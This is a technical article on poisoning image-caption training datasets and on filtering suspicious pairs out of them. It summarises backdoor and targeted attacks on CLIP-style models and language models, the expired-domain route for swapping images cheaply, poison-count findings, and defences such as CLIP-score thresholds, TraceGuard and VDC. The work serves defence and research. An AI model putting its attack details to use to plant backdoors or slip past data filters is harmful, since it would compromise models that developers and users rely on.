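# Filtering Suspicious Image-Caption Pairs Out of Billion-Scale Training Datasets

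## How image-caption datasets are collected and how they are poisoned

Models that connect pictures with language are trained on image-caption pairs, each made up of an image and the text stored with it, usually a short description from a web page. OpenAI trained CLIP, released in 2021, on about 400 million pairs, and image generators such as Stable Diffusion are trained on the same kind of data. These datasets are too large for people to check each image, so their builders write automatic rules and keep the pairs that pass.

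In data poisoning, an attacker gets a small number of chosen pairs into the dataset, sometimes a few hundred among many millions, so that the trained model does something the attacker wants. One defence is to find and delete suspicious pairs before training. A pair can be suspicious because its caption does not fit the image or because somebody has altered the image, but a poisoned pair can also look completely ordinary. What a filter can find depends a good deal on how the pairs reach the dataset.

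### From web page to training batch

A travel blogger might post a photograph of a lighthouse with the alt text "a lighthouse at dusk", which a browser displays if the picture fails to load. Common Crawl, an organisation that has archived the public web since 2008 and publishes a snapshot about once a month, then copies the page. Dataset builders, or curators, search the archive for image tags with alt text, and each match gives them an image's web address and a caption. The nonprofit LAION built *LAION-5B* (2022), the best-known public dataset, this way, and Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) did the same for *DataComp*, a benchmark for methods of choosing training data.

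Gadre and colleagues extracted alt text from every Common Crawl snapshot between 2014 and 2022 and, after removing duplicates, had about 88 billion candidate pairs. They tried to download roughly 40 billion of the images and got 16.8 billion. They used classifiers for sexual and abusive content to remove around 19% of those. Removing near-copies of the test images they would later use to evaluate models left 13.1 billion pairs, and they randomly selected 12.8 billion of them.

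LAION was stricter. Its curators dropped captions of fewer than five characters and image files under 5 kilobytes, then used an existing CLIP model to score how well each caption fit its image and discarded the low-scoring pairs. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), they had 50 billion pairs before that last step. They kept 5.85 billion, so they discarded nearly nine in ten. For CLIP, OpenAI instead searched for pairs whose text matched one of about 500,000 queries and took up to 20,000 pairs per query, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). OpenAI never released that dataset, which is probably why research on filtering relies so heavily on the public ones.

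Curators usually publish a list that pairs image addresses with captions, without the images themselves. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to storage costs, privacy and copyright; the images in LAION-5B would fill several hundred terabytes. Anyone training a model must therefore download the images from the original websites, months or years after the curators did. The training software then shuffles the pairs into batches of a thousand or more.

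Filtering can therefore happen at three points. Before downloading anything, curators have only the address and the caption, but with little computation they can discard text that is too short, abusive or repeated. After downloading the images, they can compare each one with its caption and with the other images. After the trainer's own download, someone can run the same checks on the files that will be used for training. This last round of checks is easy to skip. Gadre and colleagues distribute a precomputed CLIP score with every pair, which saves a lot of computing, but the score describes the image as it was when they downloaded it. To catch later changes, they also publish a hash of each image, a short fingerprint that stops matching if the file changes.

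### How CLIP learns from pairs

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. Training makes the arrows for similar content point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if the content is unrelated. A pair's CLIP score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of its image and caption.

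The training method, contrastive learning, works on a batch of *N* pairs at a time. For image number *i*, training pushes down this quantity, the loss:

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{i,i}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_{i,j}/\tau)}$$

Here $s_{i,j}$ is the cosine similarity between image *i* and caption *j*, and the temperature τ is a small number that sets how much differences in similarity count. The numerator contains the term for the image's own caption, and the denominator sums the terms for all *N* captions in the batch. If the image is much closer to its own caption than to the others, the fraction is near 1 and the loss is near 0. If another caption is closer, the loss is large, and the training step slightly adjusts both encoders to move the image towards its own caption and away from the others. A mirrored loss compares each caption with all the images in the same way.

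The trained model can then classify images without further training. One writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat", and picks the caption whose embedding is closest to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification, and most of the attack results below refer to it.

The formula treats whichever text is listed with an image as its correct caption, whether or not it is true. Honest mistakes do little damage because they vary. One lighthouse photo may be captioned "IMG_2041" and another "our summer holiday", but thousands of others have captions containing the word "lighthouse". Planted pairs all push the model toward the same false association. They also tend to concern one particular picture, or a pattern that hardly occurs elsewhere in the data, so there are few or no honest pairs to counteract them. This is why a training method that tolerates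 a large amount of random noise can still learn from a very small amount of deliberate noise.

### Kinds of poison

In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one chosen image or concept. For example, the model might label one particular photograph of a lighthouse as a teapot but still label every other lighthouse correctly. In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks a pattern, called the trigger, and wants the model to misclassify any image that contains it. If the trigger is a small yellow star, the model labels a dog or a bus as a teapot when the star is in the corner of the image, and behaves normally when there is no star.

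Poisoned pairs can look obviously wrong or perfectly fine. A mismatched poison has a caption that plainly does not describe the image, such as our lighthouse with the text "a blue teapot on a kitchen table". Anybody who looked at it would notice, and a scoring model probably would too. Researchers often call these "dirty-label" poisons. In a plausible poison ("clean-label" or "stealthy" in the literature), the image and caption appear to agree. For example, an attacker might take a photograph that anyone would call a teapot, caption it "a blue teapot", and change the pixels very slightly so that a model's embedding of it lands among the lighthouses. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), on attacks against image generators, makes the same division, and its clean-label examples include Nightshade, a tool artists use to alter their pictures before posting them.

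### The first demonstration

Carlini and Terzis were the first to try both attacks on CLIP-type models, in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021, presented at ICLR 2022). They trained CLIP with a ResNet-50, a fairly small image encoder by current standards, on two sets of captioned web images: Conceptual Captions (3 million pairs) and a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs.

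For targeted poisoning they chose an image at random and a wrong label at random from the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet benchmark, then added between 1 and 512 mismatched poisons. They trained 32 models and measured the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of test cases in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. Here it is the share of models that gave the image the chosen label. The ASR was about 40% with three poisons among 3 million pairs and about 20% with 15 among 15 million, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. These figures are rough, since 40% of 32 models is only about 13, but the attack clearly works.

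Training can bring a lighthouse image and a teapot caption together by moving either the image's embedding or the caption's. The attacker needs the image's embedding to move. To get this, Carlini and Terzis paired the same image with many different captions about the wrong subject, since it is easier for training to shift one image than a whole family of captions. This matters for filtering because the repeated image is not apparent from any single pair.

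The backdoor was a small checkerboard patch, covering less than 1% of the picture, pasted onto varied images whose captions all concerned the target class. At a poison rate of 0.01%, or 300 pairs in 3 million, about half of the attacks on zero-shot classification succeeded. Earlier backdoor attacks on ordinary image classifiers, where the planted images kept plausible labels, had needed around 1% of the training data. In the poisoned model, the embeddings of pictures with the patch had an average cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for unrelated pictures. None of the poisoned models did measurably worse on ordinary zero-shot tests, so benchmark scores will not reveal the attack.

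The absolute number of poisons seems to matter more than their share of the dataset, at least over the sizes tested so far. Carlini and Terzis held the number of backdoor poisons at 300 and varied the dataset from 50,000 pairs to 3 million, and the backdoor stayed about equally strong. With 75 poisons, it weakened once the dataset passed a million pairs. Training 32 models per setting would have taken too much compute, so they measured how similar the patched images' embeddings became instead of the attack success rate. In *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), a later attack that works through the captions, success climbs quickly once there are enough poisons and then flattens, at about 35 poisons when the target is a single chosen image.

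### Getting in through expired domains

All of this assumed that the attacker's pairs were already in the dataset. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker can get them there by changing images after the curators download them and before the trainer does. The holder of a web domain pays a yearly fee, and if the payments stop, anyone can buy the name. The new owner then decides what every old image address on that site returns, while the curators' published list of addresses and captions stays the same.

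They looked up every domain in ten datasets, some of them with billions of entries, in May and August 2022, and checked which of the dead ones were for sale. At prices from July 2023, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset for 60 dollars a year or less. In LAION-400M, an earlier LAION dataset of about 400 million pairs, that comes to some 40,000 images. For 1,000 dollars the share was larger, as these figures for some of the image datasets show, including two that came out after the first version of the study:

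| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en (English part of LAION-5B) | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 0.14% | 0.01% |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 0.09% | 0.01% |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have had time to lapse, but new datasets are vulnerable too. The COYO-700M figure dates from the day of release. Collecting the data had taken nearly a year, and some of the earliest sites' domains had already lapsed by then.

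People still download these datasets. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the incoming requests, answering each with an error message to avoid corrupting anyone's data. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The attacker in this scenario cannot change the captions, which Carlini and Terzis had been free to choose, but this matters little. In a local copy of LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues looked for captions that already mentioned the wrong label they wanted, on domains that together cost no more than $1,000, and replaced the paired images with their own. A CLIP model trained on the result, with 1,000 images swapped (0.00025% of the dataset), gave the chosen image the wrong label 60% of the time. In a second test, they made Stable Diffusion's safety filter flag a chosen image as sexual content more than 90% of the time.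 The 60% figure comes from one trained model and ten target classes, so it is only a rough estimate, but the attack did work on a dataset more than a hundred times larger than the 3 million pairs of the first study.

In these poisoned pairs, the caption is genuine, and both it and the original picture passed every check the curators made. The replacement picture does not fit the caption, so a filter that compares the two may catch it, provided that the filter runs on the trainer's copy.

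Carlini and colleagues also looked for evidence that someone had already done this, by searching for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different pictures. In Conceptual Captions, they compared the content of pictures from domains with more than ten images and found one candidate, which belonged to a domain squatter who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, some 183 million images had changed in some way by August 2022. They sampled a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing that looked malicious. This is only partly reassuring, because more than 4 million domains had changed images and the search ended in 2022.

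### Evidence since then

Some datasets are now better protected. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets began publishing image hashes, and Gadre and colleagues included them in their pool from the start. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) archived the images themselves, partly because other people can change what a web link returns. MMC4 and OBELISC, which mix images into running text, were released without hashes, although the attack was already public.

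Buying expired domains has become a large business. According to TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe*, the security firm Infoblox counted about 65,000 re-registrations of lapsed domains a day between January and June 2026, nearly a fifth of all new registrations. One group that Infoblox tracks holds more than 10,000 of these domains. The buyers seem to want the old sites' visitors and search rankings, and some use the domains to run malware. Nothing in the article connects them with training data, but they already control expired domains, which is what the attack requires.

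So far, the evidence of poison in real training data comes from text. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked the output of tools that website owners use to feed junk or deliberate errors to AI companies' crawlers. They found 564 distinct documents from three such sources in the Common Crawl snapshots from January to June 2026, and one older page in FineWeb, a public dataset for training language models. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) also reports early evidence that state-adjacent propaganda has entered AI training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used simulation to estimate how much of the data an attacker could poison by posting comments on other people's pages. About 3.4% of pages in a Common Crawl sample had a detectable comment section, 72% of planted comments remained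 after text extraction, and 5.5% of those pages passed the usual filters, which gives 0.13% of all documents. That percentage doesn't apply to image-caption datasets, even though they draw on the same archive, because a comment does not normally add an image with alt text.

The image poisons most likely to be in circulation come from artists. Nightshade and its sister tool Glaze add faint distortions to a picture to confuse models that train on it. The University of Cambridge (2025) put their combined downloads at almost nine million, in an account of research that found serious weaknesses in both. A picture altered this way is a plausible poison even when its caption is accurate. Zhang and colleagues counted more than 900 mentions of the two tools on Reddit but did not trace the altered pictures, which would have needed a separate image pipeline. No one has published a count of such pictures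 in LAION-5B or the DataComp pool.

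## How many poisons a filter must catch

Nobody knows which pairs in LAION-5B are poisons, so researchers test a filter by planting known poisons among clean pairs, running the filter and counting what it removes. A filter can score very well on such a test but do badly on a web crawl.

### Scoring a filter

Recall is the share of poisoned pairs that a filter removes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean pairs that it removes. Precision is the share of removed pairs that are poisoned. Recall depends only on the poisoned pairs and the FPR only on the clean pairs, so adding more clean pairs of the same kind changes neither. Precision does change, because it depends on the ratio of poisoned to clean pairs.

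Most filters give every pair a suspicion score and remove the pairs that score above a chosen cut-off. Removing more pairs raises both recall and the FPR. The AUC is the area under the curve of recall plotted against the FPR for every possible cut-off. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen poison scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean pair, so 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

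A filter can have an AUC close to 1 and still perform poorly. Suppose it ranks every poison in a billion-pair dataset as more suspicious than 99% of the clean pairs but less suspicious than the other 1%. Its AUC is 0.99, but the curator has to discard about 10 million clean pairs before reaching the first poison.

### A billion pairs with a thousand poisons

In a dataset of 1 billion pairs that contains 1,000 poisons, a filter with 90% recall and a 5% FPR removes 900 poisons and leaves 100. It also removes about 50 million clean pairs. Its precision is therefore about 0.002%, or roughly one poison in every 56,000 removed pairs.

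In general, if π is the poison rate, R the recall and F the FPR,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

When π is tiny, this is very close to πR/F. In the example R/F is 18, so poison is 18 times as common among the removed pairs as in the whole dataset. That is a real improvement, but 18 in a million is still next to nothing. Here is the same filter at different poison rates:

| Poison rate | Poisons removed per million pairs | Clean pairs removed per million pairs | Precision |
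|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 67% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 49,995 | 0.18% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.9 | 50,000 | 0.002% |

Higher recall hardly improves precision. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), which concerns attacks on AI agents' stored memories, has a similar table for a detector with 98% recall. With a 5% FPR and a poison rate of 0.01%, its precision is 0.20%, compared with 0.18% at 90% recall. Cutting the FPR to 1% raises precision to 0.97%. If one pair in a million were poisoned, a filter would have to remove fewer than one in every million clean pairs for half of its removals to be correct.

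This is why precision measured on a small test mix is a poor guide to precision on a crawl. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) measured the effect on financial data in *Prevalence Determines Precision*. Their detector scanned the price of a stock index future for sudden moves and took each one as a sign of a scheduled economic announcement, which they could check against the official record. Precision was 100% on the dates of US central bank meetings, all of which had an announcement, and 91% on the first Fridays of each month, 82% of which had one. On a much wider set of business days, about 10% of which had one, precision fell to 18%, almost exactly as the formula had predicted. The detector was accepting roughly a third of the dates without an announcement, which the test on central bank dates could not have revealed because it included no such dates.

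Recall and the FPR carry over better than precision, though not perfectly. Huang and colleagues' detector caught 90% of the central bank's announcements but only about two thirds of the other kinds. The FPR of a filter on a web crawl is easy to estimate. Almost everything in the crawl is clean, so the share of pairs that the filter removes is very nearly its FPR. Recall is harder to measure because a curator can only test the filter on planted poisons, which come from known attacks.

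How much low precision matters depends on what happens to the removed pairs. If people must check them, 50 million pairs at five seconds each would take one person about 35 working years. If the curator deletes them unchecked, precision matters much less. The curator then needs to know whether the remaining 100 poisons can still do harm and whether losing 50 million clean pairs matters.

### Does the number of poisons matter, or their share?

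In the example, the filter lowers the poison rate from one in a million to about one in ten million. That would help a lot if attacks needed to poison a certain share of the data, but if they need a certain number of poisons, 100 might be plenty, however large the dataset.

The largest test of this used text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model got about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text, designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger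 phrase. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text and ran every setting three times, for a total of 72 models.

The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, meaning how unpredictable the text was. An increase of 50 meant visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, while 100 documents never produced a working backdoor. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

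Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments that took less compute. They resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, adding poisons to create a backdoor that switches its output from English to German, and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisons were about equally compromised, whatever the rate. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on an already trained model.

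When the team packed many poisons into each batch, the attack needed more of them in total, perhaps because a model must train on poisoned data for a certain number of steps. The 100 poisons that survive our filter would nearly all land in different batches, so the attacker would need fewer of them. However, further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and the team did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training. The backdoored behaviours were also simple.

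The most direct evidence for image-caption models is still an experiment by Carlini and Terzis. A backdoor planted with 300 poisons kept its strength as the dataset grew, but one planted with 75 weakened. When they varied the size of the model, the backdoor never worked with 1 million parameters, worked erratically with 5 million, and worked every time with 30 million. Larger models trained on larger datasets may therefore be no safer.

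No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to keep the number of poisons fixed while enlarging the dataset for CLIP, for a vision-language model (one that answers in text about a picture) or for an image generator. Some studies come close. *ToxicTextCLIP* enlarged the dataset at a constant poison rate, so the number of poisons grew with it, and success rose quickly and then levelled off. If only the share of poisons mattered, success should have stayed flat, so this is some evidence that the number matters, although a larger dataset also trains a better model. The number needed varied by dataset. To make a trigger phrase bring up the attacker's class of images among the top results more than 80% of the time, 50 to 75 poisons were enough in a million pairs from Conceptual Captions, but the noisier Flickr data needed 75 to 250.

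*TooBad* (2026), an attack on image generators, succeeded 68.4% of the time at a poison rate of 0.2% and 93% at 1%. Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *ImgTrojan*, fine-tuned a vision-language model on 9,198 images, of which 1, 5, 9 or 92 were poisons. A single poison gave a success rate of 60% in one version of the attack and 0% in the other. Neither paper tested different dataset sizes.

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisons that get through, a filter needs higher recall as the attacker plants more. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, success for single images levelled off at 35 poisons. If an attack needs that many, the filter has to catch more than 96.5% of 1,000 planted poisons, or more than 99.65% of 10,000. An attacker can get around a filter with 90% recall by planting ten times as many poisons, and expired domains are cheap. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, found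 that one attack still succeeded as often after their filter removed 91% of its poisons.

More clean data can sometimes make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The model classified 9.8% of test images of those last four digits as 7 when they had the patch. This rose to 60.5% after the team added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data. Their explanation is that the patch and the digits 0 to 4 always occur together in the poisons, so either could predict the label 7, and the clean images leave only the patch as a predictor.

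The same effect appeared in language models, where the attack also needed a minimum number of poisons. With 600 poisons and 20,000 clean examples, one model showed the planted behaviour in 77.3% of its answers to prompts containing the trigger, compared with 7.7% when it was trained on 100 poisons and the same total amount of data. All of these experiments used small models or fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to CLIP. Still, a web crawl contains enormous numbers of clean pairs for contrast, so a test on a small, heavily poisoned mix could underestimate an attack.

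General damage to a model behaves differently. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) randomly corrupted a fraction of the training text of language models, with no trigger or target, and found that the models' loss on clean text grew roughly as a power of the poison rate. For this kind of harm the poison rate is the right measure, and 100 bad pairs in a billion would be far too few to notice.

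### Ranking the pairs and choosing where to cut

A filter ranks the pairs by suspicion, and then someone has to decide how many to remove. A tester who poisoned 5% of the pairs can remove the most suspicious 5%, but a curator doesn't know the poisoning rate, which may well be zero.

Removing a fixed share of pairs can leave most poisons in the dataset or needlessly discard many clean pairs. If 20% of the pairs are poisons, removing the most suspicious 5% leaves at least three quarters of them, even with a perfect ranking. Li and colleagues tried this against the BadCLIP++ attack, which still succeeded 97.6% of the time. If one pair in a million is a poison, the same 5% cut discards about 50,000 pairs for every poison in the dataset.

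TraceGuard, the filter that Li and colleagues built, chooses the cut from the data. It ranks all the pairs in five different ways and counts, for each pair, how many of the rankings place it in their top 10%. It then orders the pairs by one of the rankings and tries a series of cuts. For a cut that removes a fraction *p* of the data, it calculates the contrast *c*, which is the average count among the removed pairs minus the average among the rest. Among cuts with a contrast of at least 1, it picks the one with the largest value of

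$$p\,(c - 2)$$

The factor *p* favours removing more pairs, but only while the removed pairs still stand out. A later step can replace the removed set with a better-defined one. At the 20% poison rate, this adaptive method cut the success rate of BadCLIP++ to 4%.

However, a good cutoff doesn't help if the filter ranks the poisons badly. TraceGuard missed the BadCLIP++ poisons at all four of the nonzero rates below 5% that Li and colleagues tried. Poisoning rates on the web are probably much lower than that, and the attack on LAION-400M by Carlini and colleagues worked at 0.00025%. TraceGuard also removed 5–10% of the pairs from clean datasets with a single source and 20% from clean datasets with several, because some ordinary pairs will always look stranger than the rest. A web crawl mixes far more sources, so the loss there could be larger.

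Filters are easier to compare when their rankings are judged separately from how much data they remove. If two filters each remove 5% of the same data, the one with higher recall has the better ranking. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison by randomly deleting as many pairs as TraceGuard had removed. The BadCLIP++ attack then succeeded 88.8% of the time, compared with 4.2% after TraceGuard, so the benefit came from which pairs TraceGuard removed.

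### Which clean pairs a dataset can lose

Losing 50 million clean pairs is less serious than it sounds, since LAION's curators deliberately discarded nearly nine in ten of their candidates. If the filter's mistakes fall mostly on blurry thumbnails and captions like "IMG_2041", the curator would have thrown out many of those pairs anyway. Mistakes spread evenly over the dataset also do little harm, because every subject keeps about 95% of its pairs.

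False positives become a problem when they are concentrated on a few subjects. Suppose a dataset has 40 pictures of a rare orchid and a filter that looks for unusual pairs removes 30 of them. The overall FPR does not visibly change, but the model may never learn to recognize the orchid. Many subjects have this few examples. *ToxicTextCLIP* reports that in a sample of a million captions, more than half of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which are mostly everyday objects and animals, had fewer than 30 suitable captions. A billion-pair crawl has more examples of these classes, but it also includes much rarer subjects.

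Halder and colleagues analysed a version of this problem in a simplified regression model where rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. Their training procedure limits the influence of any example beyond a threshold. A higher threshold preserves more of the information in rare clean examples but also gives the poisons more influence on the result. The best threshold depends on the poison rate, which the curator does not know.

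Removing honest pairs about a rare subject may also help an attacker, since those pairs would counteract a false association. A curator can look for this by comparing removal rates across subjects. Li and colleagues also warn that a filter that removes more pairs from some websites than from others changes the make-up of the dataset, and that a removal does not prove that whoever posted the picture meant harm.

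## Image-caption agreement and CLIP-score thresholds

An obvious defence against mismatched poisons is to measure how well each caption fits its image and delete the pairs that match worst. LAION's curators did this to get better training data, but the same measurement can also serve as a security check.

### The score and the cut-off

For an image *I* and a caption *T*, the formula for the CLIP score is

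$$\text{score}(I,T) = \frac{E_{\text{image}}(I)\cdot E_{\text{text}}(T)}{\lVert E_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert\,\lVert E_{\text{text}}(T)\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths, so the score depends only on their directions. Some papers report the cosine distance instead, which is 1 minus the score, so a large distance means a poor fit.

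Most good captions have a CLIP score between 0.2 and 0.4, far below 1, because the training loss depends only on how much higher an image's own caption scores than the others in the batch. CLIP's temperature settled at about 0.01 during training, so if the correct caption scores 0.1 higher than another, its term in the softmax is about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times larger. The loss is then nearly 0, and further training hardly raises the score.

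Filters rely on small differences in CLIP score. For LAION-400M, the curators discarded pairs that scored below 0.3. For LAION-5B, they set the threshold at 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for captions in other languages, which they scored with a multilingual model. These thresholds don't transfer well from one CLIP model to another, because each model has its own typical range of scores.

A curator can avoid this problem by ranking the pairs and keeping a top percentage. Mahmoud, Elhoushi and colleagues kept the top 20% in *Sieve*, a method for choosing training data. Whether a poisoned pair survives then depends on how its score compares with the rest of the pool, whereas with a fixed threshold it depends only on the pair's own score.

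### Testing a threshold against poison

Yang, He and colleagues (2022) tested a fixed threshold as a defence in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP on about 161,000 image-caption pairs from Flickr30k and PASCAL, two photo datasets with several captions per image. Of these pairs, 125 (0.08%) were poisons that matched sheep captions with pictures of aeroplanes. They then searched a set of test pictures with sheep captions and recorded the rank of the first aeroplane in the results. Its average rank was 51.0 with a clean model and 2.2 with the poisoned one.

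For the defence, they scored every pair before training, using a different CLIP model from the one they would train. Clean pairs centred on a cosine distance of about 0.75 (a score of 0.25) and poisons on about 0.85 (a score of 0.15). They removed every pair with a distance above 0.80 (a score below 0.20). After training on the remaining pairs, the first aeroplane appeared at position 49.6, almost the same as with the clean model. In ordinary searches, the right picture was among the first ten results for 97.0% of captions, compared with 97.1% for the clean model.

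They did not report how many clean pairs the filter removed, but a rough calculation shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Suppose the scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03, an invented but plausible figure. A threshold of 0.20 is then 1.67 standard deviations from each group's mean, so the filter misses 4.8% of the poisons and removes 4.8% of the clean pairs. In a dataset of a billion pairs with 1,000 poisons, 48 poisons survive and 48 million clean pairs are lost. Raising the threshold to 0.23 leaves only about four poisons but removes about 250 million clean pairs.

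This was an easy test for the filter. People wrote the captions in both collections to describe the pictures, so few clean pairs had low scores. On the web, a clean lighthouse photo captioned "IMG_2041" may score no better than a poison. All of the poisons were also mismatched, so we can learn little from the result about plausible ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that a trainer could label a random sample of pairs by hand to find a good threshold. At their poison rate, a sample of 1,000 pairs would contain fewer than one poison on average, and at one in a million it would almost certainly contain none. The trainer could still learn the clean pairs' scores, but would have to guess the poisons' scores.

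### Where the scores overlap

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, ran a harder test on Conceptual Captions, whose text comes from the web. They poisoned 0.5% of the data with each of nine backdoor attacks in turn and measured how many clean pairs a CLIP-score filter would have to remove to catch every poisoned pair. Of the four attacks shown in the table, BadNets pastes a small patch onto the image, and Blended mixes in a faint second picture. LC ("label-consistent") uses images that already fit the target label, and BadCLIP uses a trigger designed with CLIP's embeddings in mind.

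| Attack | AUC of the CLIP score | Clean pairs removed to catch every poison |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.996 | 34.1% |
| Blended | 0.995 | 29.1% |
| LC | 0.786 | 40.3% |
| BadCLIP | 0.901 | 64.8% |
| Average of all nine | 0.961 | 45.8% |

To catch every BadNets poison, the filter has to remove a third of the clean data despite an AUC of 0.9964, because the single best-hidden poison sets the cutoff. That AUC means that, for the average poison, only 0.36% of clean pairs look more suspicious. At most 3.6% of the poisons can therefore have more than 10% of clean pairs ranked above them, so a cutoff that removes 10% of clean pairs catches at least 96.4% of the poisons. For BadCLIP, the same calculation gives almost no guarantee.

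The deep cuts that LAION's curators made for quality would presumably have caught many of these poisons as well.

Chen and colleagues also tried to improve the score itself. Some images score low with any caption, so they estimated how well each image could score. A small network from a captioning model turns the image's embedding into the text embedding that a fitting caption might have. Their measure is the gap between two similarities:

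$$\Delta = \left|\,\text{sim}(\text{image},\ \text{generated text}) - \text{sim}(\text{image},\ \text{actual caption})\,\right|$$

A large gap suggests that the caption is wrong, not just that the image is hard to describe. When the model was trained only on the pairs that this measure marked as confidently clean, seven of the nine attacks failed completely. But even this better measure of agreement was not enough on its own. BadCLIP still succeeded 89.3% of the time, and ImageNet accuracy fell to 30.2%, about half the 59.7% that a model trained on clean data reached, because too few pairs were left to train on. A second stage, which compares suspicious captions with one another, raised accuracy to 58.2% and cut BadCLIP's success rate to 0.3%.

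### What the score gets wrong in ordinary pairs

Mahmoud and colleagues give four examples of benign web pairs that CLIP misjudges. A picture of the Sphinx captioned "The Great Sphinx of Giza" scored 0.25, and a picture of an indoor pool captioned "A view of the interior pool" scored 0.23. A picture of a living room with a couch scored 0.30 with a caption about the best places to stay in Kaikoura, New Zealand, and a picture of a construction site scored 0.31 with a caption about an evacuated area and a closed road. A threshold of 0.28 would discard the two accurate pairs and keep the two mismatched ones.

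They attribute these errors to CLIP's own training data. On the web, pictures of hotel rooms often appear beside the names of holiday destinations, so the model learned to associate them. The score partly measures whether an image and a text tend to appear on the same kind of page, which is a looser condition than whether the text describes the image. A poison filter that uses the score can therefore reject accurate but unusual captions and pass false ones that might plausibly accompany the picture.

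CLIP can also give a pair a high score because the caption's words are printed in the image, as on a poster, whatever else the image shows. A filter may then keep the pair even if the caption doesn't describe the scene. Mahmoud and colleagues mention T-MARS, a method that detects text in images and covers it before computing the score.

To address this, Mahmoud and colleagues have a captioning model describe the image several times and compare these descriptions with the web caption. They first delete phrases such as "a photo of" from both, since these make any two captions look alike, then use a small language model to measure the similarity in meaning and keep the highest score. The Sphinx scored 0.91 and the pool 0.65, while the living room scored 0.12 and the construction site 0.21. The captioning model was trained on 14 million pairs, far fewer than CLIP's 400 million but more carefully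 chosen. They tested the method only on the quality of models trained on the filtered data, so how well it works against poisoning is unknown.

### Asking a model about the picture

A vision-language model can answer questions about an image, which gives a filter more information than a single similarity score. *VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses this to check the labels of image-classification datasets. For each label, ChatGPT writes a few questions, such as "Is the object in the image designed for flying in the air?" for an aeroplane. InstructBLIP, a 2023 vision-language model, then answers these questions about the image, plus two general ones about what the image shows. The filter removes the image if fewer than half of the answers fit its label.

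Zhu and colleagues tried six backdoor attacks with wrong labels, with poison rates of 9–10%:

| Dataset | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | 99.9% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet-100 (100 classes) | 99.9% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet-Dog (10 breeds of dog) | 98.7% | 4.1% |

The dogs were hardest, presumably because the model sometimes confuses one breed with another. On CIFAR-10, training on the filtered data cut the average attack success rate from 98.0% to 1.6%, with no loss of accuracy.

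The filter's recall and false positive rate barely changed when Zhu and colleagues cut the poison rate to a tenth. This is expected, because the filter evaluates each image separately, so the number of other poisons doesn't affect it. TraceGuard, which looks for pairs that stand out from the rest of the data, missed the BadCLIP++ poisons when the poison rate was low. Evaluating images separately is therefore an advantage on a web crawl, where poisons are probably very rare.

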